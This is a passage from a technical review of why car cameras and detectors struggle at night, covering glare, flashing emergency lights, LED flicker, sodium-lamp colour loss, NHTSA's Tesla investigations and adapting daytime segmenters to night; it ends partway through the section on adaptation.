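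An enhancer can also use knowledge from outside the image. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) adapted a large image generator to redraw dark photographs under even lighting. They tested it on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs with 12 classes of object. A detector trained and tested on the redrawn images scored 87.1 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, compared with 73.6 to 76.6 for six other enhancers. This is by far the strongest result for enhancement. The gain over the best competing enhancer was smallest for people, from 81.3 to 85.1.

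The result doesn't contradict the inequality, because the generator has learned from many other pictures what objects usually look like. That knowledge can help it complete a faint outline, but if the camera recorded nothing, the generator can only fill in something plausible, which on an unlit road is usually more road. Averages over photographs in which the objects are faintly visible don't cover that case.

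Xu, Gao and colleagues also ran the system in a driving simulator, where it helped a car avoid traffic cones on a racetrack at night. To save computation, they designed it to start redrawing only when the detector's most confident box scores below 0.3. On a real street, one well-lit car would keep that score above 0.3, so redrawing wouldn't start even if the detector had missed a pedestrian in dark clothing.

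## Headlight glare and flashing emergency lights

At night, a lamp that shines into a camera's lens can hide whatever is next to it. The lamp's brightness exceeds the sensor's dynamic range and saturates the pixels that image it. Light also reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens and scatters from scratches and dirt. Some of this light forms flare, which appears as streaks, rings and coloured patches that can cover part of a vehicle or look like another lamp. The rest spreads more evenly as veiling glare, a haze that leaves a dark object's outline in place but lowers its contrast.

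For an object darker than its background, the contrast is

contrast = (Lb − Lt) / (Lb + Lv)

where Lb, Lt and Lv are the luminances of the background, the target and the veil. The veil brightens target and background equally, so it cancels out of the difference but still enlarges the denominator. Suppose the road behind a pedestrian has a luminance of 1 candela per square metre and the pedestrian has 0.5. Without a veil, the contrast is 0.5. A veil of 4 lowers it to 0.5 / 5, or 0.1.

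Software could subtract a veil of known brightness and restore the contrast, but it couldn't remove the noise the veil adds. If each unit of luminance yields 10 electrons per pixel, the pedestrian differs from the road by 5 electrons with or without the veil. The veil adds 40 electrons to every pixel, along with their shot noise. With a read noise of 2 electrons, the noise in the difference rises from 4.8 electrons to 10.1, which roughly halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

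### Flare added to driving images

In *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, Ma and Aelterman measured how flare affects detection by adding artificial flare to 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. They added one sun flare to each daytime image and placed up to six flares over lamps in each night image. The detector, YOLOv5m, was trained on BDD100K images without added flare. They rated the flare on each detected object by how much it changed the object's pixels.

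They also tested a remedy that adjusts the detector's confidence to the amount of flare:

score = log₁₀ [P(a | object, m) / P(a | no object, m)]

Here, a is the confidence and m is the strength of the flare. If a detection with a confidence of 0.4 is usually a real car under strong flare but a false alarm in clear conditions, the formula raises its score under flare and lowers it in clear conditions. The table gives average precision out of 100, with and without this adjustment.

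| Objects | Moderate flare or worse | Adjusted | Severe flare | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 64.2 | 64.6 | 59.3 | 60.1 |
| Traffic lights | 70.0 | 72.3 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| Traffic signs | 69.5 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 74.0 |

Vehicle scores fall by about 5 points between moderate and severe flare. Traffic lights and signs score higher under severe flare, which suggests that the groups differ in other ways, since the flare itself can't be improving the scores. The calculation starts from boxes that the detector produced, so a car completely hidden by flare probably doesn't lower the score. The adjustment helps a little, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. In the experiment, however, Ma and Aelterman knew the exact strength of the flare because they had the same picture without it, while a car would have to estimate the strength.

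### Emergency lights and falling confidence

The added flares were steady, like most headlights and street lamps, but *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) examines the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. The researchers fitted ordinary cars with emergency lights and filmed them with seven driver-assistance cameras: the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, the camera of another partial-automation system from an unnamed maker, and five cheaper units that warn drivers of hazards such as drifting out of lane. They then ran the recordings through four common detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), all trained on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs. They had no access to Tesla's own detector.

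In the Tesla recording, a white Honda Civic had its emergency lights off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off but fluctuated once they were on, sometimes falling below 0.4 for YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN. SSD's confidence was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in one with them on. Footage from the other cameras produced similar fluctuations of varying size.

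To check whether the flashes caused the swings in confidence, Feldman and colleagues pointed a light sensor at one set of lamps. The sensor's signal and the confidence of all four detectors had a frequency peak at about 1.3 cycles per second. Each flash changed the car's colours and brightness in the image, which probably made it look less like the cars in the training photographs.

The effect depended heavily on the lamps. With one set, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames, but with another, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. The confidence rose and fell in the same way when Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers with Faster R-CNN, although trackers link detections from frame to frame and might be expected to bridge short gaps.

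Darkness widened the swings. The researchers placed a phone camera 5 metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and recorded it ten times as daylight faded. With the emergency lights off, confidence stayed high even in the dark. With them on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 at 0 lux. (They give the brightest level as 160,000 lux, which is more than midday sun provides, so that reading is probably wrong.)

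Veiling glare would behave in the same way. If the road had a luminance of 1,000 by day and a pedestrian 500, a veil of 4 would lower the contrast only from 0.5 to 0.498. Exposure time probably contributes too. Cameras generally need longer exposures at night, and slower shutter speeds made the confidence less stable in a separate test in the dark.

The effect also changed with distance. Feldman and colleagues filmed the Fiesta with the phone from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres, and average confidence was highest at 10 metres. Closer in, the lamps saturated much of the image. Farther away, the glare covered more of the car, which filled only 0.9% of the frame at 30 metres. In the worst frames at both 3 and 30 metres, Faster R-CNN didn't detect the car.

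These distances are short for a motorway. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The experiments therefore don't cover the distances at which the software would have to recognise a parked fire engine to avoid hitting it.

Feldman and colleagues first tried to restore the detectors' confidence with four existing programs that remove flare from photographs, testing them on frames from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.63 on the original frames and between 0.44 and 0.59 on the cleaned ones. The programs improved the picture without helping the detector, as did most of the enhancers Wang, Yang and colleagues tested on their track.

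Their remedy, Caracetamol, uses two copies of the detector. An image filter removes the glow of the flashes from each frame and passes the result to a copy that they retrained on night images with artificial flashes. The original detector still processes the unfiltered frame, and software merges the two sets of bounding boxes, so the car keeps every detection it would have had without Caracetamol. The table shows how the filter and the retraining affected average confidence on the YouTube frames.

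| Detector | Original | Filter only | Retraining only | Filter and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The filter never helped without retraining. Retraining produced nearly all of the gain for Faster R-CNN, while YOLOv3 needed both the filter and retraining. With both, the gap between YOLOv3's lowest and highest confidence shrank from 0.69 to 0.23, and the share of its detections with confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%. The filter adds about 5 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card.

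Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Training that raises a detector's confidence near flashing lights could also lead it to mark cars on empty stretches of road. Feldman and colleagues don't report how often the retrained detectors make this error.

### Tesla crashes at emergency scenes

Feldman and colleagues began this work because Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot, the company's partial automation. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021. Its opening notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), lists eleven crashes since January 2018, which injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, but the notice gives no exact number.

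That proportion is hard to interpret without knowing how many such scenes Teslas passed by day and by night. Tired drivers could also cause more crashes at night, regardless of what the camera recorded.

By June 2022 the total had reached sixteen crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the document that upgraded the investigation. The agency had added six crashes, including some into road maintenance trucks, and removed one because the parked vehicle was out of traffic and had no lights on.

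In most of the sixteen crashes, the car gave a collision warning immediately before impact, and in about half it applied its emergency brakes. The cars therefore usually detected something ahead, but too late to avoid the crash. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact.

Fluctuating confidence can't easily explain such a long failure on its own. At 1.3 cycles per second, the lights would flash about ten times in 8 seconds, and in the experiments confidence recovered between flashes. Flashing lights could still contribute if the software needs several detections in a row before it acts, or if the glare hides a vehicle continuously at longer distances. Tesla used radar as well as cameras until mid-2021, so most of these cars probably had radar, which darkness and flashing lights don't affect. But cruise control systems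 of that period often ignored radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

PBS reported that NHTSA asked how Teslas detect flashing lights, road flares and reflective vests, and how they respond to low light. In autumn 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot to improve its detection of emergency lights in low light, and NHTSA asked why the company hadn't issued a recall, according to Fortune (2022). The update shows that Tesla thought detection could be better, but it doesn't show that poor detection caused the crashes.

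NHTSA's eventual finding was about drivers. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, including those involving emergency vehicles, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these 211 crashes, and in 59 it was at least 5 seconds.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive for a system that handled so much of the driving. It acknowledged that some hazards exceeded Autopilot's ability to detect objects or plan a path, but treated this as a reason drivers had to pay attention. Its published analysis doesn't sort the crashes by lighting or assess the effect of flashing lights.

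Tesla followed the same reasoning in its December 2023 recall, which strengthened driver warnings in about 2 million cars. NHTSA closed its investigation on that basis (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024) and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

A later case centres on camera performance in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable partial automation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In further crashes in similar conditions, it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

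Tesla estimated that an updated method for recognising a degraded view might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know which cars had that update. Tesla also says that its software can now read photon counts directly from the sensor and that this eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. The investigation isn't specific to night, since low sun also causes glare.

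### Detecting a car before it comes into view

Headlights can also help a camera. On a dark, winding road, drivers often notice an oncoming car by its light on a guardrail or in the trees before they see the car itself. Most detectors can't use this clue, because they learn to draw boxes around objects with clear outlines. In an earlier experiment, people noticed oncoming cars about 1.7 seconds sooner than a production camera system of the time.

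Ewecker, Asan and colleagues (2021), in *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, built a system at Porsche to close that gap. It detects patches that are brighter than their surroundings, and a small neural network identifies which of them come from a vehicle's headlamps. The system estimates the distance to each patch from its position in the image, assuming a flat road. A tracker reports a patch only after it has appeared in at least five frames.

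In tests on 39 sequences recorded on two-lane roads, the system reported the oncoming car an average of 1.6 seconds before the production system did, and about as early as a person would. Without the tracker's delay, the lead was 2.1 seconds, but with less protection against false alarms. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 80 metres in 1.6 seconds. The averages exclude processing time. The production system detected no vehicle in 18 of the 39 sequences, so its average comes from the other 21.

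An early warning of this kind is enough to prepare for an oncoming car, but it doesn't give the position needed to steer around one. A reflection on a guardrail is in a different place from the car itself, and the system's typical distance estimate for reflections and other indirect light was about a third too short.

Ewecker and colleagues used the warning to control a glare-free high beam, a headlamp made of many separately adjustable pixels. The camera finds other vehicles, and the headlamp switches off only the pixels that would dazzle their drivers. UN rules require the sensor for such a beam to detect an oncoming vehicle at 400 metres on a straight, level road. On bends and crests, a car can appear suddenly at much shorter range, but the light its headlights cast ahead gives the headlamp time to react.

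The same headlamps could also help the car's own camera. Where a dipped beam would light only a pedestrian's legs, an adjustable headlamp can light the whole person if no other driver is in that direction. Raising the intensity in that direction from 10,000 to 40,000 candela would give someone 100 metres away 4 lux instead of 1, and each camera pixel covering the person would collect four times as many electrons.

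A beam pattern designed for cameras could do more than one designed for drivers, such as briefly lighting a place where the detector has made a low-confidence detection. But Ewecker and colleagues designed their beam to avoid dazzling people and did not measure whether the extra light improved pedestrian detection.

US headlight rules may soon change. In October 2026, NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* that it would work with manufacturers and safety groups on new rules. The topics include glare for other road users, automatic high beams, and how the height and aim of headlamps affect what drivers can see. The stated reasons for the changes concern human vision, and the announcement does not mention cameras.

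### Glare in police crash records

Police attribute few crashes to headlight glare. Brumbelow (2026), in *Headlight glare in police-reported crash data*, examined crashes in 11 US states from 2015 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Police recorded glare in only 0.1% to 0.2% of night crashes, and the share hardly changed as headlights improved. Most crashes involving any kind of glare happened in daylight, when the sun was low.

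These figures describe human drivers, and may be too low even for them, because an officer usually learns about glare only if a driver mentions it. They can't show how often glare causes a camera-based system to miss a car. A driver who was looking away would not know that the system had stopped detecting the car in front, and police reports don't ordinarily record a detector's confidence. If the driver braked in time, there would be no crash to record. Glare also affects eyes and cameras differently. Brumbelow found that drivers most often responded to headlight glare by drifting out of the lane, whereas in the emergency-light experiments, the detectors' confidence that a car was present fell.

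Measuring camera failures requires records from the cars. In July 2026, NHTSA instructed Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to list the visibility alerts that drivers received before each relevant crash and the time between the last alert and the impact. Tesla must also state the greatest distance at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. NHTSA did not request the same distances at night, and its letter includes darkness as an example of a condition that a car may be able to clear with its headlights.

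## LED signals and sodium street lamps

Some lamps cause perception failures because of how they produce light, regardless of their brightness. A pulsing LED traffic signal can appear unlit in a video frame, and a sodium street lamp can prevent a camera from telling colours apart.

### How a lit signal can look dark

Engineers often dim an LED by switching it on and off very quickly, a method called pulse-width modulation. The larger the fraction of each cycle the lamp is lit, the brighter it looks. In a white paper on car cameras, the engineering association IEEE (2018) puts the rate at up to several hundred pulses a second, and most people see a steady light above about 90. Tail lamps and daytime running lights often work this way, according to *What the Flicker Is Going on Here* (2024).

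A camera with a short exposure can miss the pulses of an LED light, an effect called LED flicker. The white paper shows this in two consecutive frames of a junction, where a traffic signal is red in the first frame and all its lamps look off in the second.

Suppose a lamp pulses f times a second and is lit for a fraction d of each cycle. An exposure of length t catches some light if it starts during a pulse or less than t before one. Those starting times add up to d/f + t in a cycle that lasts 1/f, so for an exposure that starts at a random moment:

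chance of catching some light = min(1, d + f × t)

A lamp that pulses 100 times a second (100 Hz) and is lit 30% of the time is dark for 7 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle. A 1-millisecond exposure has a 0.4 chance of catching some light (0.3 + 100 × 0.001), so the lamp looks dark in six frames out of ten. Only an exposure of at least 7 milliseconds is certain to catch some light.

| Frequency | Fraction lit | Chance at 1 ms | Chance at 5 ms | Exposure needed for certainty |
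|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Hz | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 10 ms |
| 100 Hz | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 7 ms |
| 200 Hz | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 | 3.5 ms |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 ms |

An exposure that catches some of a lamp's light may still catch too little to show that the lamp is on. In the 100 Hz example, a 7-millisecond exposure might catch the whole pulse or only a small part of it. An exposure that lasts a full cycle always collects the light of one full pulse, whenever it starts. Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021), in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, therefore treat 11 milliseconds as the minimum for cameras that must handle lamps at 90 Hz and above. They simulated lamps at four frequencies, from 70 to 415 Hz, and found less flicker with 11-millisecond exposures than with 5-millisecond ones.

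Software can tolerate a few dark frames if it stores what the signal showed a moment earlier, but successive frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, each frame falls a third of a cycle later in the flicker of a 100 Hz lamp, so the 1-millisecond exposure records the lamp as lit in one or two of every three frames. At exactly 90 Hz, three whole cycles fit between frames, so the lamp appears lit in every frame or dark in every frame. At 90.1 Hz, the exposures drift through the cycle once every 10 seconds. A lamp lit 30% of the time then appears dark for about 6 seconds at a stretch, during which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 90 metres.

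Drift can also make a steady lamp appear to blink. Wittpahl and colleagues point out that at 30 frames a second, a 180 Hz lamp looks steady, while a 180.5 Hz lamp appears to brighten and dim every two seconds, not much slower than a turn signal. An automated car might then mistake a steady red signal for a flashing red, which in the United States lets a driver proceed after stopping.

The same arithmetic makes flicker easy to miss in testing. Sumner (2020), in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, simulated a laboratory test in which a 30-frame-a-second camera films a pulsing lamp. The largest gap the video left in the lamp's 360-degree cycle was 318 degrees when the lamp pulsed at 150 Hz, but 2.2 degrees at 151 Hz. A car could therefore pass a signal many times in a road test without its camera capturing the part of the cycle that causes trouble.

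### Longer exposures and slower pixels

Flicker is mainly a daytime problem. In sunlight, a camera may need exposures under a millisecond to avoid saturation. Lengthening an exposure from 1 millisecond to 7 gives every pixel seven times as much light and makes motion blur seven times longer. However, 7 milliseconds is a short exposure for night driving. For the camera described earlier, turning at 10 degrees per second, the blur would be about 2 pixels.

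At night, exposures of 16 to 30 milliseconds always include a pulse from a 100 Hz lamp. But when a camera merges long and short exposures, the short one can still miss the pulse. In the sensor that Oh and colleagues describe, the second exposure is 126 times shorter than the first. If the first lasts 16 milliseconds, the second lasts 0.13 milliseconds and has only a 0.31 chance of catching a pulse from the example lamp. The long exposure still records the light, but a red lamp that saturates the sensor tends to look white. Depending on how the software merges the two exposures, the signal could appear in the wrong colour or unlit.

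Sensors designed to reduce flicker expose a pixel for longer than the pulse cycle while keeping it from saturating, as the camera maker e-con Systems' *What is LED flicker mitigation* (2023) explains. Some use the less sensitive area of a split pixel. If a lamp fills the main area in 0.1 milliseconds, an area with the same capacity and a hundredth of the sensitivity takes 10 milliseconds to fill, long enough for a full cycle at 100 Hz. Others give the pixel a larger full-well capacity, and still others instead collect light in many brief slices spread across the cycle.

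Sumner judged in 2020 that flicker-reducing sensors were far from solving the flicker problem in all cases. Cameras can avoid flicker from mains-powered lamps by matching their exposure to the known mains frequency, but vehicle lamps and electronic signs have no common frequency.

Pulsing LEDs faster would help every camera. The American Traffic Safety Services Association's *Stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the LED flicker rate safety issue* relays a suggestion from experts that road LEDs should pulse at more than 200 Hz, a figure that also appeared in a draft of the US manual on traffic signs and signals. At 200 Hz, though, a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure would still miss the lamp in half of all frames if the lamp were lit for 30% of each cycle.

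The manual's eleventh edition has a new part on automated vehicles, which Maryland DOT (2024) calls the first US regulatory standards document to guide agencies on preparing roads for them. Wisconsin DOT's version, *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*, advises agencies that want to accommodate these vehicles to consider the refresh rate of LED signals and signs. It gives no minimum rate and doesn't require agencies to follow the advice.

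### What the IEEE standard measures

Car makers and their suppliers long had no agreed way to describe a camera's image quality. The standard IEEE 2020-2024 now sets out methods for testing it in car cameras (IEEE, 2024). Imatest, which sells camera-testing tools, says on its page *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* that the standard appeared in March 2025 and covers flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, sharpness, contrast and flicker.

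The working group behind the standard developed three flicker measures. Wittpahl and colleagues give their definitions as they stood in 2021:

- Flicker modulation index = 100 × (highest signal − lowest signal) / (highest signal + lowest signal)
- Flicker detection index = the probability that (signal − background) / background reaches a set threshold
- Modulation mitigation probability = the probability that the signal is within a set tolerance of the level expected from the lamp when on

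*A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) explains that the modulation index is particularly useful for measuring bands of light and dark. These bands appear when a pulsed lamp lights the scene and the sensor exposes its rows one after another, so some rows miss the pulse. The detection index shows whether the camera can distinguish the lamp from its background.

For the 100 Hz lamp against a nearly black background, a 1-millisecond exposure would have a detection index of about 0.4, the chance calculated above. A 7-millisecond exposure would raise the detection index almost to 1, but the modulation index would stay near 100 because the recorded brightness would still vary from almost nothing to a full pulse. A 10-millisecond exposure would reduce the modulation index to 0.

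Image Engineering, a laboratory that sells test equipment, says in *Image Quality Factors* that modulation mitigation probability is the main flicker measure in the published standard. The 2021 simulation exposed a flaw in the draft version, which compared the lamp's peak brightness with the total light the pixel collected over the whole exposure. Every 11-millisecond exposure got a perfect score, even for lamps lit only 10% of the time. Wittpahl and colleagues said the working group would have to fix this before publication.

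The detection index seems more relevant to automated driving at traffic signals, because the software needs to detect which lamp is lit often enough to act, and it can usually do so even if the brightness varies. Still, a high index doesn't guarantee that a detector will identify the signal correctly. In 2018 the working group said it still hoped to establish the link between flicker scores and computer vision performance.

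### Thin evidence on detection under flicker

The evidence that LED flicker makes driving software miss signals or vehicles consists mostly of example frames and reasoning about timing. It doesn't show how often this happens on real roads.

*Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) reports the nearest controlled experiment, though it involved neither LEDs nor cars. The paper describes filming motionless 3D models and counting the objects that several detectors found in each frame. With motion and video compression already eliminated, replacing flickering fluorescent light with flicker-free light made the counts steadier. The counts still fluctuated noticeably, so flicker was only one of the causes.

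*Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes how pulsed light deliberately aimed at a driver-assistance camera produced glare and a dark band across the road, but the pulses of ordinary lamps aren't timed to disrupt a camera. Feldman and colleagues tested emergency lights that flash slowly enough for people to see, and found that flare from these lights lowered detectors' confidence.

### Colour under sodium light

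For each pixel, a camera records

signal = sum over wavelengths of (lamp light × surface reflectance × filter sensitivity)

If a lamp emits no light at a wavelength, the surface's reflectance at that wavelength has no effect on the signal. *Spectral Identification of Lighting Type and Character* (Elvidge, Keith and colleagues, 2010) measured the light from 43 lamps and found large differences in how much of the visible range each type covers.

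| Lamp | Main visible emission |
|---|---|
| Low-pressure sodium | One line at 589 nanometres (yellow-orange) |
| High-pressure sodium | A dense cluster of lines from 569 to 616 nanometres, with minor lines in the blue |
| White LED | A blue peak at 450–460 nanometres and a broad band from green into red |

Low-pressure sodium light has effectively one wavelength, 589 nanometres, so every surface gives the same ratio of red to green to blue, set by the camera filters' sensitivities at that wavelength. Surfaces differ only in brightness. If that ratio is 50 to 25 to 1, a white road marking might produce 400, 200 and 8 electrons in the red, green and blue pixels, and the darker road 100, 50 and 2. Yellow paint that reflects as much light as the white at 589 nanometres also produces 400, 200 and 8.

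White balance would make the white marking look white by doubling the green values and multiplying the blue ones by 50, giving 400, 400 and 400 for both markings. This would remove the orange cast but leave a black-and-white image in which the two paints are identical. It would also amplify the noise. With a read noise of 2 electrons, the road's blue signal of 2 electrons has a noise of about 2.4. After multiplication, the signal is 100 and the noise is about 120.

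High-pressure sodium lamps preserve more colour than low-pressure ones. Their spectral lines span a wide enough range that red paint reflects more light at one end than at the other, and the camera's red and green filters respond differently across that range. *Human alteration of natural light cycles* notes that people can distinguish some colours under these lamps. The camera's blue pixels still receive little light, so blues are hard to tell from dark greys.

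More elaborate colour correction reduces colour errors under LED light but does not eliminate them. In *Off the Planckian Locus*, Tedla, Little and colleagues (2025) used four cameras to photograph a chart of 24 colours under 790 mixtures of LED light. They treated each colour as a direction in space and measured error as the angle between the corrected colour and the true one. For a Pixel phone, the usual correction left an average error of 4.6 degrees, and a small neural network reduced it to 3.6. Even the best possible correction matrix, calculated from the chart's known colours, left an error of 2.8 degrees.

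Part of the remaining error occurs because surfaces that reflect light differently can produce the same camera signal. Tedla and colleagues explain that this is more common under narrow-band light and that ordinary colour correction can't resolve it. *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026) likewise reports that errors rise consistently as the light's band narrows.

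On real streets, sodium light mixes with light from other lamps. If a sodium lamp gives a pedestrian 10 lux and the car's headlamps add 4, more than a quarter of the light is white, which restores some colour. But ordinary white balance assumes a single light source and often gives poor results in mixed light, according to *Auto White-Balance Correction for Mixed-Illuminant Scenes* (2021). It must also estimate the colour of the light from a dark image, which *CHROMA-MILL* (2026) describes as almost unexplored for severe underexposure.

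### Which objects depend on colour

Color confusion under sodium lamps probably matters most for lane markings, at least in the United States, where yellow lines separate opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes in the same direction. A segmenter that confuses the two colors could still find the edge of the lane but misjudge which way traffic flows beyond it. Red and blue signs both look dark under low-pressure sodium lamps, although their shapes and lettering remain visible.

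Traffic signals produce their own light, so a sodium lamp doesn't change their colour. But a distant low-pressure sodium lamp can look like an amber LED signal, because the LED emits light close to the lamp's 589 nanometres and a camera records nearly the same colour from both. The software then has to tell the two apart by position, size and the signal's housing.

People and cars come in so many colours that a detector has to recognise them largely by shape. Sodium light can still hide an edge of that shape. For example, a blue coat and a grey road that reflect equally at 589 nanometres merge in the image, however much light the camera collects.

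The colour-correction studies measure colour error and don't test for missed road users, so it is uncertain how many detections are lost to this effect. The closest result is RAWild's finding, described earlier, that a raw detector's score drops sharply when the colour of the light differs from that in its training data. That loss may come largely from unfamiliarity, which training on images taken under sodium lamps could reduce, but such training couldn't help a detector distinguish two surfaces that give the same signal.

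### White LED street lamps

White LEDs emit light across roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so all three colour filters receive a useful signal. Cities have been moving towards LEDs, but high-pressure sodium lamps still produced about half of the artificial light in the European Union in 2015, according to *Optimized Performance Parameters for Nighttime Multispectral Satellite Imagery*. Each conversion changes how a street looks at night, so recordings made under the old lamps become less representative as training data.

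A broader spectrum does not brighten the dark gaps between lamps. *Usage of Vertical Fisheye-Images to Quantify Urban Light Pollution on Small Scales* records the road luminance on a street lit by high-pressure sodium in Eisenstadt, Austria, as 2.2 candela per square metre under a lamp and 0.1 midway between two lamps. If a pixel collects 220 electrons from the brighter patch, it collects 10 from the darker one in the same exposure. With a read noise of 2 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 15 to 2.7.

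LED street lamps can produce pools of light too. Their lenses direct light more precisely than a sodium lamp's reflector. Depending on the lamp's design and the spacing of the poles, this can spread light evenly along the road or give each pool a sharper edge. A person standing between pools may appear as a silhouette against the next pool or blend into an unlit verge. If the lamps are dimmed by pulsing, short camera exposures can add dark bands across the image, while exposures that last one or more full cycles largely avoid them.

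## Adapting daytime segmenters to night

Labelling night recordings is slow, especially for segmenters, because every pixel in their training images needs a class. Domain adaptation avoids much of this labelling by taking a model trained on labelled images of one kind, such as streets by day, and training it further on unlabelled images of another, such as streets by night.

The usual starting point is Cityscapes, a set of labelled daytime street images from central Europe. HRNet, a segmenter trained on Cityscapes, scores 80.4 mIoU out of 100 on that dataset. It scores 20.6 on night images from a Swiss driving dataset (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, *ACDC*, 2021).

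### Labelling what nobody can see

An annotator who has only a single night image has to guess whether a black area above the road is sky, a building or trees. BDD100K, the public driving collection used in the flare experiments, has 345 night images with a label for every pixel. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) reports severe labelling errors in about 70% of them, often sky labelled as building. A segmenter tested on such images is marked wrong when it correctly identifies a mislabelled area.

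The Dark Zurich dataset shows the same places by day, at twilight and at night. A car with a camera drove several laps in separate parts of Zurich, repeating each lap on the same day as the light faded. Each dark image was then matched to the nearest daytime image using GPS readings. The training set has 3,041 day, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all without labels. Another 201 night images, from two other laps, are labelled, with 50 for validation (checking a model during development) and 151 for testing.

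ACDC, from the same group, covers fog, night, rain and snow. It has 1,006 labelled night images, with 400 for training, 106 for validation and 500 for testing, and no place appears in more than one set.

Annotators labelled Dark Zurich and ACDC in two stages. In the first, they saw only the night image and labelled only what they could identify with certainty. In the second, they also saw the matching day image, which might show that a black patch was a building. ACDC's annotators could also watch the video around each frame. Pixels that remained unclear got no label and don't count in the scores. A separate mask marks pixels as "invalid" if annotators couldn't identify them from the night image alone. In Dark Zurich, about a quarter of all labelled pixels are invalid.

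The Dark Zurich labels seem fairly reliable, since two people who labelled the same 20 images agreed on 93.5% of the pixels. But a daytime image of the same place helps annotators identify only things that stay there, so they could label a pedestrian too dark to see in the night recording as the road behind them. If a model also missed the pedestrian, the test would count its answer as correct.

Dark Zurich's scoring lets a segmenter answer "invalid" wherever its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The score for each class is the uncertainty-aware IoU:

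UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TP, FP and FN count correct, false and missed pixels, as in ordinary IoU. TI counts pixels of the class that both the segmenter and the annotators marked invalid. FI counts pixels of the class that the segmenter marked invalid although people could identify them.

In the earlier example, the segmenter labelled 600 of 1,000 person pixels correctly and also labelled 200 road pixels as person, giving an IoU of 0.5. If it now labels 250 of the 400 missed pixels "invalid", and the annotators had marked 200 of those 250 as invalid, the UIoU is (600 + 200) / (600 + 200 + 200 + 150 + 50), or 0.67.

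Letting a segmenter answer "invalid" where its confidence is low only helps if those are the regions people can't identify. On Dark Zurich, the best threshold raised the scores of four segmenters by 2 to 3 points. On ACDC's night images, where the score is an average over many thresholds, DeepLabv3+ scored 59.1 using its own confidence and 59.2 when it never answered "invalid". Using the annotators' masks as its confidence raised the score to 67.1. The segmenter's confidence was therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image were unreadable.

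### Gradual adaptation through twilight

The first version of Dark Zurich came with GCMA, a method published in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) and revised in 2020 as MGCDA. Both methods assume that a daytime model makes fewer mistakes at dusk than at midnight, so its labels for dusk images are a safer basis for the next round of training.

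Both methods begin with RefineNet, a segmenter trained on Cityscapes, and adapt it in two steps:

1. To reach twilight, the model trains on Cityscapes images that another network has redrawn to look like dusk, which keep their human labels. It also trains on real Dark Zurich day images, using its own predictions as labels. Such predictions are called pseudo-labels.
2. To reach night, it trains on Cityscapes images redrawn as night and on real twilight images with pseudo-labels from the model of step 1.

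At each step, the training error is the sum of the errors on the two sets. The redrawn images have unnatural textures, but their labels are correct, whereas labels for the real images are less reliable. Real night images are used only to train the redrawing network.

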